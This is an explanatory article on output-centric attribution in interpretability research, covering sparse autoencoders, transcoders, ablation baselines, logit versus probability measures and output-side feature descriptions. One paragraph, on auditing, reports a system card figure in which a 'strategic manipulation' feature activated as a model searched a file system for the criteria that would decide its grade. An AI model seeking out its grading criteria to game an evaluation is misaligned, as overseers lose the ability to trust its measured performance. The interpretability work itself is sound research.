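# Measuring which generated tokens a model feature influenced

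## Features, output tokens and the two ways to describe a feature

Output-centric attribution is a method from interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a language model as it produces text. The method takes one feature, a unit of the model's internal activity that is on to some degree at each word, and estimates how much it changed the prediction of each word the model went on to write. Most work on features instead studies the texts that switch a feature on. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called output-centric analysis, which scores the words generated after a feature has come on and highlights those the feature influenced.

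### How a transformer writes a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the work of layer $l$ at token position $t$ as two additions:

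$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line is attention. Each attention head $h$ gives a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds in transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, scaled by the weights. This is the only step that moves information between positions, and it only moves it forwards. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of units called neurons that works on one position at a time.

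Both steps add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, one can single out a contribution and ask what difference it made.

After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final residual stream, giving a vector $h$, and takes the product $\ell_v = u_v \cdot h$. This number is the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

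$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell_w}}$$

Suppose the text so far ends in "trade" and the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2 for "deal", 1 for "war" and 0 for "route". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If something inside the model adds 1 to the logit of "war", then "war" and "deal" each have a probability of about 47%, and "route" drops to about 6%. The probability of "deal" falls by about twenty percentage points even though its logit stays the same, because probabilities must sum to one. Adding the same amount to all three logits would not change the probabilities.

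The software running the model then picks a token, usually by drawing at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A feature that is on at one position can influence later tokens in several ways. It can affect the very next token through the residual stream at its own position. Attention heads at later positions can copy what it added into the residual stream there. The token it helped to produce also becomes input for everything that follows. Once the text contains "war", for example, the rest of the sentence will be about a war, even if no later attention head reads what the feature added.

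### Where features come from

Some neurons have a clear meaning, but many do not, even though the neuron is the obvious unit to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity. A leading hypothesis is that it results from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons.

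Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning from the start, but came to think this would not work, because training favours lower loss and a neuron with several meanings can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the token with certainty there and gives the other three tokens equal probability elsewhere, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7.

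The alternative is to leave the model alone and train a second, much simpler network to take its activity apart afterwards. Such a network is a dictionary, and the commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed independently at about the same time. For a vector of model activity $x$, the SAE computes an activation for each feature $i$ and then rebuilds $x$ from those activations:

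$$z_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds when it is on, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants learned in training. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty pushes most $z_i$ to zero on any given token.

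Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. SAEs have since become routine. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. These SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 largest activations on each token, instead of using a penalty to keep activations sparse.

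A transcoder has almost the same equations and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

$$z_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

with training that minimises $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. An SAE therefore describes what is present in the model at some point, while a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation. That makes it easier to trace how one feature feeds another, since the many neurons of the MLP no longer lie in between. The substitution does not seem to cost legibility. Dunefsky and colleagues looked through 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

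Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Its prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. A feature here has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

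All of these dictionaries are approximations, with sizable errors. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original model got right with under 80% confidence, so easy prompts did not inflate the figure. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and that doubt extends to any measurement of a feature.

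### What switches a feature on, and what it makes the model say

The features in a dictionary come without names. Researchers usually name a feature from its inputs. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and ask another language model what those passages have in common. OpenAI started doing this on a large scale, using GPT-4 to label GPT-2's neurons. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also interprets transcoder features from the inputs that maximise their activation.

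The other way is from the output side, by the tokens a feature makes more or less likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a faithful description needs both, and their leading example shows why. One feature fires mainly on sentences about competitive business and finance. Labelled from its inputs alone, it is a business feature. But when it is on, it promotes the concept of war. Put together, the two halves describe something neither would suggest separately: a feature that brings in war where the talk is of commerce or society, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". (They compare several procedures for writing output-side descriptions, and those belong with the question of what a feature promotes in general.)

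A blog version of the work, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, adds the example of a feature from Google's Gemma 2 model that activates on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year" and "inauguration day". It also describes a hypothetical feature that activates on dangerous requests and promotes refusal. Someone who saw only the input-side label "dangerous requests" might switch this feature off to make the model safer, but doing so would make it less safe.

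The text that activates a feature can differ from the tokens the feature promotes. This is unsurprising, because a language model predicts what comes next, and business talk need not be followed by more business talk. SAE training doesn't force the two to match either. Bricken and colleagues point out that the training doesn't use a decoder vector's effect on the model's output. They treat this as an advantage, since the output effects can then serve as an independent check on a feature's meaning.

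How often do they come apart? Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 and found them similar in 41% of cases. In 23% the output side was a broader version of the input side, in another 23% the two combined into a fuller meaning, as with "war", and in 13% they had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to gather evidence on 250 features of the same model family, and then classified the 215 for which both descriptions had passed their tests:

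| Relation between the sides | Share of features | Example: fires on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No link established | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The gap between 41% and 29% probably reflects how each team defined "similar" more than differences between the features, and both teams left out features they could not describe well from both the input and output sides. Even so, for more than half the features in each sample, an input-side label alone would have left out a good part of what the feature does.

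Ameisen and colleagues find that features tied to particular input tokens are common in early layers, and features that promote particular output tokens are common in late ones. They name the late features by their effect, so a "say DAG" feature is one that raises the logit of the token "DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label from their input or output tokens. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes the same three types in its instructions for a labelling model. The model is to use the texts that activate a feature as its main evidence, because lists of promoted tokens can be noisy. But if the promoted tokens form a tight cluster, such as a single city, the model should prefer that cluster to a broader label.

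### From a general description to a single text

Both kinds of description cover what a feature tends to respond to and what it tends to promote across many texts. Output-centric attribution is narrower. It measures which tokens in a single text were affected after the feature was active, and by how much.

Suppose a model has written "The tariffs turned a trade dispute into a trade war, and steel prices rose", and the war feature was active at the second "trade". That token is the source position, and each later word whose prediction one wants to explain is a target position. The feature's general description suggests that it influenced "war". That may be right, but the description doesn't show how much the feature contributed. The words "turned a trade dispute into a trade" could have made "war" nearly certain even without the feature, in which case the feature added little. The description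 also doesn't show whether the feature influenced a word unrelated to war, such as "prices", which it could have done through an attention head that attended to "trade".

Researchers who label features want to know which output tokens a feature influenced because this gives them cleaner evidence. A labelling model that receives whole passages has to work out which words matter. Golimblevskaia and colleagues mark the output tokens that the feature influenced, so the labelling model only has to describe what those tokens have in common.

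Auditors ask this question when they want to know why a model did something harmful, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did for OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Anthropic used SAE features for a similar purpose in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. One figure shows a "strategic manipulation" feature activating as the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its grade. Next to the transcript, the figure lists the texts that most activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes. These are both general descriptions of the feature, and neither shows whether it influenced the search commands the model wrote. In some investigations, Anthropic also computed gradient attributions from the model's outputs back to its features to identify which ones mattered causally.

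## Deciding what to measure

There are several correct ways to measure how much the war feature influenced the word "prices". One researcher might switch the feature off at a single word and record the change in a logit, while another might switch it off throughout the text and record the change in a probability. Both could call the result the feature's influence, even though the two numbers could differ widely.

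All such measurements compare two runs of the model. Let $s$ be the source position, $t$ the target position, $z_{i,s}$ the activation of feature $i$ at the source, and $m_t$ whatever number describes the prediction of the token $y_t$. The effect is then

$$E_i(s \to t) = m_t - m_t\left[z_{i,s} \leftarrow \beta_i\right]$$

The first term comes from the original run, and the second from a run in which the researcher sets the feature to its baseline $\beta_i$ at position $s$. A positive result means the feature raised $m_t$. A transformer predicts each token at the position just before it, so $m_t$ comes from position $t-1$, and $s$ can be at most $t-1$.

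The feature's activation and the output token need separate position indices. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use one index for both, so their formula strictly covers only the next token. They also apply it to later tokens, for which the two positions differ.

### One position or all of them

A feature can be on at several positions in the same text. In "The tariffs turned a trade dispute into a trade war", the war feature might be on at both occurrences of "trade". Removing it at one of them measures what that occurrence contributed. Removing it everywhere before the target measures what the feature contributed as a whole:

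$$E_i(\text{all} \to t) = m_t - m_t\left[z_{i,s} \leftarrow \beta_i \text{ for every } s < t\right]$$

The effect of removing a feature at two positions together need not equal the sum of the effects of removing it at each position alone. If later layers need only one of the two signals to predict "war", removing either changes little, but removing both changes a lot. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) score passages of input text and compare the summed scores of a set of passages with the effect of deleting the whole set. Earlier work on input text often found that simple sums predict the joint effect well, but those results don't establish that the same is true for features.

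Ameisen and colleagues treat a feature at each token position as a separate item. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead average a feature's score over all the tokens of a prompt. Averaging works well for finding features that matter to a behaviour in general, but it hides high scores that occur at only a few tokens. If a feature scores 2.4 at one token of a hundred-token prompt and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.024.

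### What counts as absent

The second run needs a value to replace the feature's own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious choice, is an arbitrary value for a model component, and that there is no reason to think it is neutral for the model. Common alternatives are the component's average over a reference set of texts and its value on another prompt.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains the usual worry about replacing a component's output with zero. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can put later layers into unusual states. Replacing the output with its average disturbs later layers less, because the average keeps whatever the component writes on most texts. In the paper's experiments, zeroing was so disruptive that the researchers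 had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance.

The worry is weaker for sparse features. An SAE feature is off on nearly every token, so its normal value is zero and its average is usually close to zero. The baseline matters more for neurons, which are often active to some degree, and for the quantity that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use. They skip the SAE's encoder and project the model's activity onto the feature's decoder vector. That projection has no particular tendency to be zero, and their baseline is its average over a large set of prompts.

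*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a feature's value with the constant that least harms the model's performance. By construction, this constant gives the lowest measured importance of any replacement that ignores the current input. All such replacements remove the same information about the input, so any extra damage from using zero or an average comes from the replacement value itself. A large measured effect can therefore partly reflect a bad baseline.

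Replacing a value with one from another prompt compares the text with one particular alternative, so the result depends on which prompt the researcher picks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them, so they averaged across prompts. The choice doesn't always matter. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that help a model continue sequences such as days or numbers, got much the same results with averages as with values from other prompts.

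This kind of baseline can also reveal the effect of a feature that is off. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are active by default and that a familiar name suppresses. These features are off for a question about Michael Jordan, so they score exactly zero against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead their value on the same question about an invented "Michael Batkin", the score can show that suppressing them helped the model answer.

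### Which number describes the prediction

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the logit of the token the model generated. A logit is simple to work with but is meaningful only relative to the other logits.

In an invented example, a token has a probability of 0.70, its main rival has 0.29, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.01. A feature adds 2.4 to the first token's logit and doesn't change the others. The token's odds, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Subtracting 2.4 from the logit multiplies the odds by $e^{-2.4}$, about 0.09. Without the feature, the odds are 0.21 and the probability is 0.21/1.21, or about 0.17, so the rival would be the most likely token.

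Now suppose the feature adds 2.4 to every logit. Softmax cancels the addition:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_v + 2.4}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w + 2.4}} = \frac{e^{2.4}\, e^{\ell_v}}{e^{2.4} \sum_w e^{\ell_w}} = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$$

The token's probability is 0.70 with or without the feature, but the feature still scores 2.4 when measured on the raw logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the gradient of any single logit arbitrarily without changing the model's loss. The paper concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

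McGrath and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\hat{\ell}_v = \ell_v - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{w} \ell_w$$

Centring the logits removes any effect a feature has equally on all tokens, but not an effect it has equally on a token and its close rivals, because the average is taken over a huge vocabulary in which almost no token has a real chance of appearing. If the feature in the invented example adds 2.4 to the logits of both the token and its main rival, its effect on the token's centred logit is still almost 2.4, even though removing the feature would lower the token's probability only from 0.70 to 0.64.

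| Number measured | Feature raises only this token | Feature raises every token | Feature raises this token and its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Logit minus average logit | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Logit minus rival's logit | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | 1.39 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 0.53 | 0 | 0.06 |

Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and traced what led to "basketball". Features for sport in general raised the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports together. Features linked to Jordan led to basketball features, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Both groups contributed to the output "basketball", but mainly the second explains why the model didn't output "football". Measuring influence on the difference between the two logits separates the groups. The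 *circuit-tracer* software library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) accepts such a difference as its target.

The target can also be longer than a token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the log-loss of a whole completion, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. They then generate a second completion, from the same prompt but without the behaviour they are studying, and subtract its score. This should cancel much of what the two completions have in common.

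Log-probability responds to changes in rival tokens, but it barely moves when a token is nearly certain. If the token in the example had a probability of 0.999, lowering its logit by 2.4 would reduce its probability to 0.989 and its log-probability by only 0.01. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a study of how training data affects a model's outputs, shows that in general the gradient of the log-probability shrinks in proportion to $1-p$. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, would still fall by the full 2.4. They are therefore better for finding out which features supported the word, while log-probability is better for judging whether the word would have appeared anyway, because its small change correctly reflects that the word would still be very likely.

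### Which routes through the model count

The total effect includes every route inside the model from the feature to the prediction. It is $E_i(s \to t)$ as defined above, with every later step recomputed.

The direct effect includes only what the feature adds straight to the output, with everything else kept at its original value. For a logit it is

$$\text{DE}_i(s \to t) = \begin{cases} (z_{i,s} - \beta_i)\, \dfrac{d_i \cdot u_{y_t}}{\sigma_{t-1}} & \text{if } s = t-1 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } s < t-1 \end{cases}$$

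where $d_i$ is the decoder vector, $u_{y_t}$ is the unembedding vector of the written token (including the learned gains of the final rescaling), and $\sigma_{t-1}$ is the factor by which the model divided the residual stream in the original run. The second case follows because only attention moves information between positions. In the tariff sentence, the war feature at the second "trade" can have a direct effect on "war" but none on "prices".

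McGrath and colleagues also define an indirect effect, which keeps the feature as it was and gives everything downstream the values it would have had after the removal:

$$\text{IE}_i(s \to t) = m_t - m_t\left[z_{i,s} \text{ as it was, later steps as if } z_{i,s} = \beta_i\right]$$

For "prices", the total effect is entirely indirect.

One might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing something can also break the later steps that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues tested this on whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and found that the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. They explain this with a toy model whose output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is the part under study, with the value $u$, and $f$ is a later part that responds to it. The direct effect of $x$ is $u$, but its total effect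 can be zero for two reasons:

- **Erasure.** The later part always cancels the earlier one, so $f = -x$. The output is 0 with or without $x$.
- **Self-repair.** The later part does nothing while $x$ is intact and supplies $u$ once $x$ is gone. The output is $u$ either way.

A total effect of zero shows only that the output would have been the same without $x$. This can happen through erasure, where $x$ contributed nothing to the result, or through self-repair, where $x$ produced the result but something else would have produced it if $x$ hadn't.

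Feature tracing often uses a measure between the direct and total effects. Ameisen and colleagues let a feature's contribution travel through attention heads to later positions, but keep the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the later MLP outputs as they were:

$$\text{FE}_i(s \to t) = m_t - m_t\left[z_{i,s} \leftarrow \beta_i;\ \text{attention weights, rescaling and later MLPs as they were}\right]$$

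Each remaining step is then linear, so a single backward pass can compute the effect for many features at once. Hanna and colleagues call this a direct effect too, but unlike McGrath and colleagues' direct effect, it can cross positions. A paper that reports direct effects therefore has to define the term.

A measure that keeps the attention weights fixed leaves out any influence on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The measure includes the influence of the earlier "Sally", but not the influence of the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which led the head to attend there.

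### The text as written or a new text

The measurements so far keep the words the model wrote. If a researcher removes the war feature at "trade", the next word is still "war" when the model predicts "prices". The score for "prices" therefore leaves out any effect the feature had by causing the model to write "war".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure influence on a whole generated sequence by the drop in its log-probability when they delete part of the input. The same measure works for a feature at a position $s$ in the prompt. If the completion $Y$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $E_i$ measures the log-probability of each, then

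$$\log p(Y) - \log p\left(Y \mid z_{i,s} \leftarrow \beta_i\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_i(s \to t)$$

The total includes a term for the feature's effect on "war". If the model samples words from its own unmodified probabilities, the total is also the exact change in the log probability that it would write this text again. The total doesn't show what the model would write instead.

That requires free generation, in which the model writes new continuations after the change. The natural measure is then the frequency of some event $B$, such as the appearance of the word "war" anywhere in the text:

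$$\Pr(B) - \Pr\left(B \mid z_{i,s} \leftarrow \beta_i\right)$$

This includes the feature's indirect influence through the words already written, but we can no longer compare the texts word by word, because the tenth word of the new text may not correspond to the tenth word of the old one.

### What a feature could do and what it did

The gradient of $m_t$ with respect to a feature's activation gives the change in the prediction per unit of activation, for small changes. Multiplying it by how far the activation was from its baseline gives an estimate of what the feature did in this text:

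$$\text{could: } \frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}} \qquad\qquad \text{did: } (z_{i,s} - \beta_i)\, \frac{\partial m_t}{\partial z_{i,s}}$$

Suppose feature A has a gradient of 0.4 and an activation of 6, and feature B has a gradient of 3 and an activation of 0. With zero as the baseline, A contributed 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and B contributed nothing. B would still be the better choice for steering, since each unit of B has more than seven times the effect of a unit of A.

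Dupre la Tour and Mossing use attribution rather than the gradient alone because they want features that actually caused a completion, which have to be both influential and active. For the same reason, they recommend using completions that the model sampled. A researcher can compute a score for text that someone else wrote, but the model may have been unlikely to generate it.

The baseline also affects this distinction. If the baseline is B's average activation, say 0.1, then B's score becomes −0.3, and B being off counts as a small influence against the token.

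### The Attribution Contract

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the researcher states which question they answer. The paper contrasts language models with classifiers, which give one output and so have one obvious thing to explain. A language model makes many predictions, and its own earlier words are part of the input to the later ones. "What explains the output?" can therefore mean several things, and one method applied to one text can correctly give a different result for each meaning.

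A contract, in Nguyen's sense, specifies five things, and most of them have a counterpart for features:

| Element | For input words | For an internal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Logit, log-probability or probability | The same |
| What stays fixed | Often the words generated so far | Also attention weights and later MLP outputs |
| Output explained | A token or a longer span | The same |
| Process of generation | Word by word, or by refining a whole text | The same |
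| What can receive credit | Prompt words, generated words or both | Features at particular positions |

Nguyen's main example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier words can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to treat the first result as if it showed which prompt words mattered. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might see most of the credit on the summary's earlier words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

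Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, to assign credit to tokens for a model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's generated words received 29% of the credit, the question received 25%, and the system prompt and formatting tokens received the rest. When Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive credit, the ranking of the prompt's words changed, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order.

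The choice of score mattered about as much. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and rankings based on the log-probability and the probability had a correlation of 0.47. The second correlation is partly a result of the method. At any single point, the gradient of a token's probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of its log-probability, so a simple gradient would rank the words identically under both scores. The rankings can differ only if the method adds up gradients along a path where $p$ changes or combines several target tokens.

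These correlations are far from zero, so a word that matters under one contract often matters under another. "No fixed meaning" therefore overstates the experimental results. The strongest influences may remain strong when the question changes, but the order of the rest is unreliable.

Nearly the same fallacy applies to features. Once a model has written "war", features that respond to the word activate at that position and may dominate the scores for the words that follow. Features active in the prompt may still have been important, since they may be the reason the model wrote "war".

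The percentages don't carry over, because they come from input words, short answers and one attribution method. Features also raise two problems that input words don't. One is that a feature can switch on another. If the first acts only through the second, both can receive full credit for the same effect, and adding up total effects across features then counts it twice. The other is that the choice of baseline can determine whether a feature's score is zero. Nguyen uses a blank input throughout and doesn't list the baseline separately in the contract.

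Anyone reporting an attribution score for a feature should therefore state:

- the feature, and the position or positions at which they changed it
- the baseline
- the target token or completion, and the number that describes its prediction
- which later steps they recomputed and which they kept as they were
- whether they kept the original text or let the model write a new one
- whether the score is a gradient, a gradient times a change in activation, or the measured result of a removal

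## What a feature promotes in general

A researcher can make a first guess about a feature's influence without these measurements or the generated text. A feature's decoder vector is fixed, so the feature pushes the model's internal state in the same direction whenever it is on. Several methods use this to estimate which tokens a feature usually makes more likely. They work from the model's weights or from averages over unrelated texts, so a researcher can run them once per feature and reuse the result for every text.

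### Projecting the decoder vector onto the vocabulary

The cheapest method treats the decoder vector as if it were the final residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this VocabProj, short for vocabulary projection. Many other researchers call it the logit lens, after an older technique that decodes a model's intermediate state as though the model had stopped there. Feature $i$ gets a score for every token $v$:

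$$w_v = u_v \cdot \text{norm}(d_i)$$

Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step. The researcher then sorts the vocabulary by score. The feature promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. Gur-Arieh and colleagues pass the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to a language model, which writes a description of the feature.

Ignoring the rescaling, suppose the war feature's decoder vector scores 0.4 for "war", 0.05 for "route" and −0.1 for "deal". At an activation of 6, the feature adds 2.4, 0.3 and −0.6 to the three logits, and at an activation of 3 it adds half as much to each. The order of the tokens stays the same, so a single list covers every activation level.

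VocabProj therefore gives the direct effect from the previous section, per unit of activation and for all tokens at once. It leaves out the later layers, which matters little for a feature near the end of the model, but dozens of attention and MLP steps may still transform the output of an early-layer feature.

TokenChange, the other method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose, includes those steps by running the model:

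1. Run the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position.
2. Set the feature to a chosen activation $m$ and run the model on the same passages again.
3. Average the change in each token's logit over all $N$ positions.

$$\Delta_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\ell_v^{(n)}[z_i \leftarrow m] - \ell_v^{(n)}\right)$$

The 20 tokens that rise most and the 20 that fall most then go to the describing model.

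Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative and TokenChange causal, because only TokenChange intervenes in the model. But it intervenes on unrelated passages, where the feature would normally be off. A feature that promotes "war" after text about business might have a different effect in a recipe.

The result also depends on $m$, and no single setting was best for every model. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of the tokens that a feature promotes most strongly under steering appear in TokenChange's list. Raising $m$ from 1 to 10 increased the share from 5.9% to 9.7% on the small model Gemma 3 270M, but reduced it from 13.6% to 12.7% on GPT-2 small.

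### Testing the descriptions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested their feature descriptions by steering. They gave the model three open-ended beginnings, such as "I think", and held the feature at a fixed value while the model wrote up to 25 tokens. They did this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, which produced 12 short texts. They made two more sets of 12 by steering with two random features. A language model then picked the set that best matched the description. It would be right a third of the time by guessing.

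The table shows how often the judge picked the right set, in percent, with margins of error of two to three points. "Activating texts" means the usual input-side description. The last column is for all three descriptions placed one after another.

| Features | Activating texts | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, residual-stream SAE | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
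| Gemma 2, MLP SAE | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1, residual-stream SAE | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1, MLP SAE | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 |

The paper's figures for this test only partly support its conclusion that output-side descriptions beat the usual kind across all models and feature types. Both output-side methods do better than activating texts in four of the seven rows, sometimes by no more than the margin of error. For Llama 3.1's residual-stream features, VocabProj does clearly worse than activating texts, and TokenChange does about the same. The combined description beats activating texts in every row, which is better evidence that the output side adds something.

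MLP features score lower than residual-stream features in each model that has both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream only gradually, so their features may be harder to steer with. Descriptions from activating texts did hardly better than chance for the MLP features of Gemma 2 and GPT-2. VocabProj did better on features from later layers, as expected, since it skips the layers after the feature.

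The order reverses on the input side. The team had a language model use each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average than the second. For Gemma 2's MLP features, 50.4% of descriptions based on activating texts passed, compared with 20.9% of VocabProj descriptions.

Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features. Their ratings followed the same general pattern, although VocabProj did slightly worse on the output side than expected from the automated test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think people may struggle to notice subtle changes spread over many texts. They also acknowledge that the automated output test is fairly noisy.

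The team estimates that, for all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needs about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, and TokenChange about 390 times less, even when the search for those texts covers only 25,000 short passages.

Output-side lists can also help find inputs that activate "dead" features, which never activated on the reference texts and so have no example texts to describe. These make up to 29% of the dictionary in some Gemma 2 SAEs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 dead features. A language model wrote 150 of the prompts from the output-side descriptions, and the rest were strings of tokens from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists. Of the residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one prompt, as did 9% of the MLP features. In most of these cases, a single listed token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

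With so many attempts per feature, this was a lenient test. Gemma 2's design probably also explains part of the success with residual-stream features. The model uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them as outputs, and Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report that the encoder and decoder vectors of the model's SAE features are closely aligned. A token that such a feature promotes is therefore likely to activate it too.

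### Features without a clear list

VocabProj lists ten top tokens for any vector, even a random one, so the list is informative only if its tokens have something in common. To measure how often they do, Liu and Deng checked whether a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings, whether the model's own vectors for those tokens are similar, and whether the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. They call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three checks.

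In Gemma 2, 24.0% of features passed in the 2B model and 25.6% in the 9B model. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B it started near zero and climbed to over 50% in the last layer. Llama uses separate vectors for reading tokens and for scoring them. When Liu and Deng compared the encoder vectors with the input tokens instead, Llama's scores were very high in the early layers but soon dropped to almost nothing. So its early features mostly recognise tokens, and VocabProj can't show what they are for.

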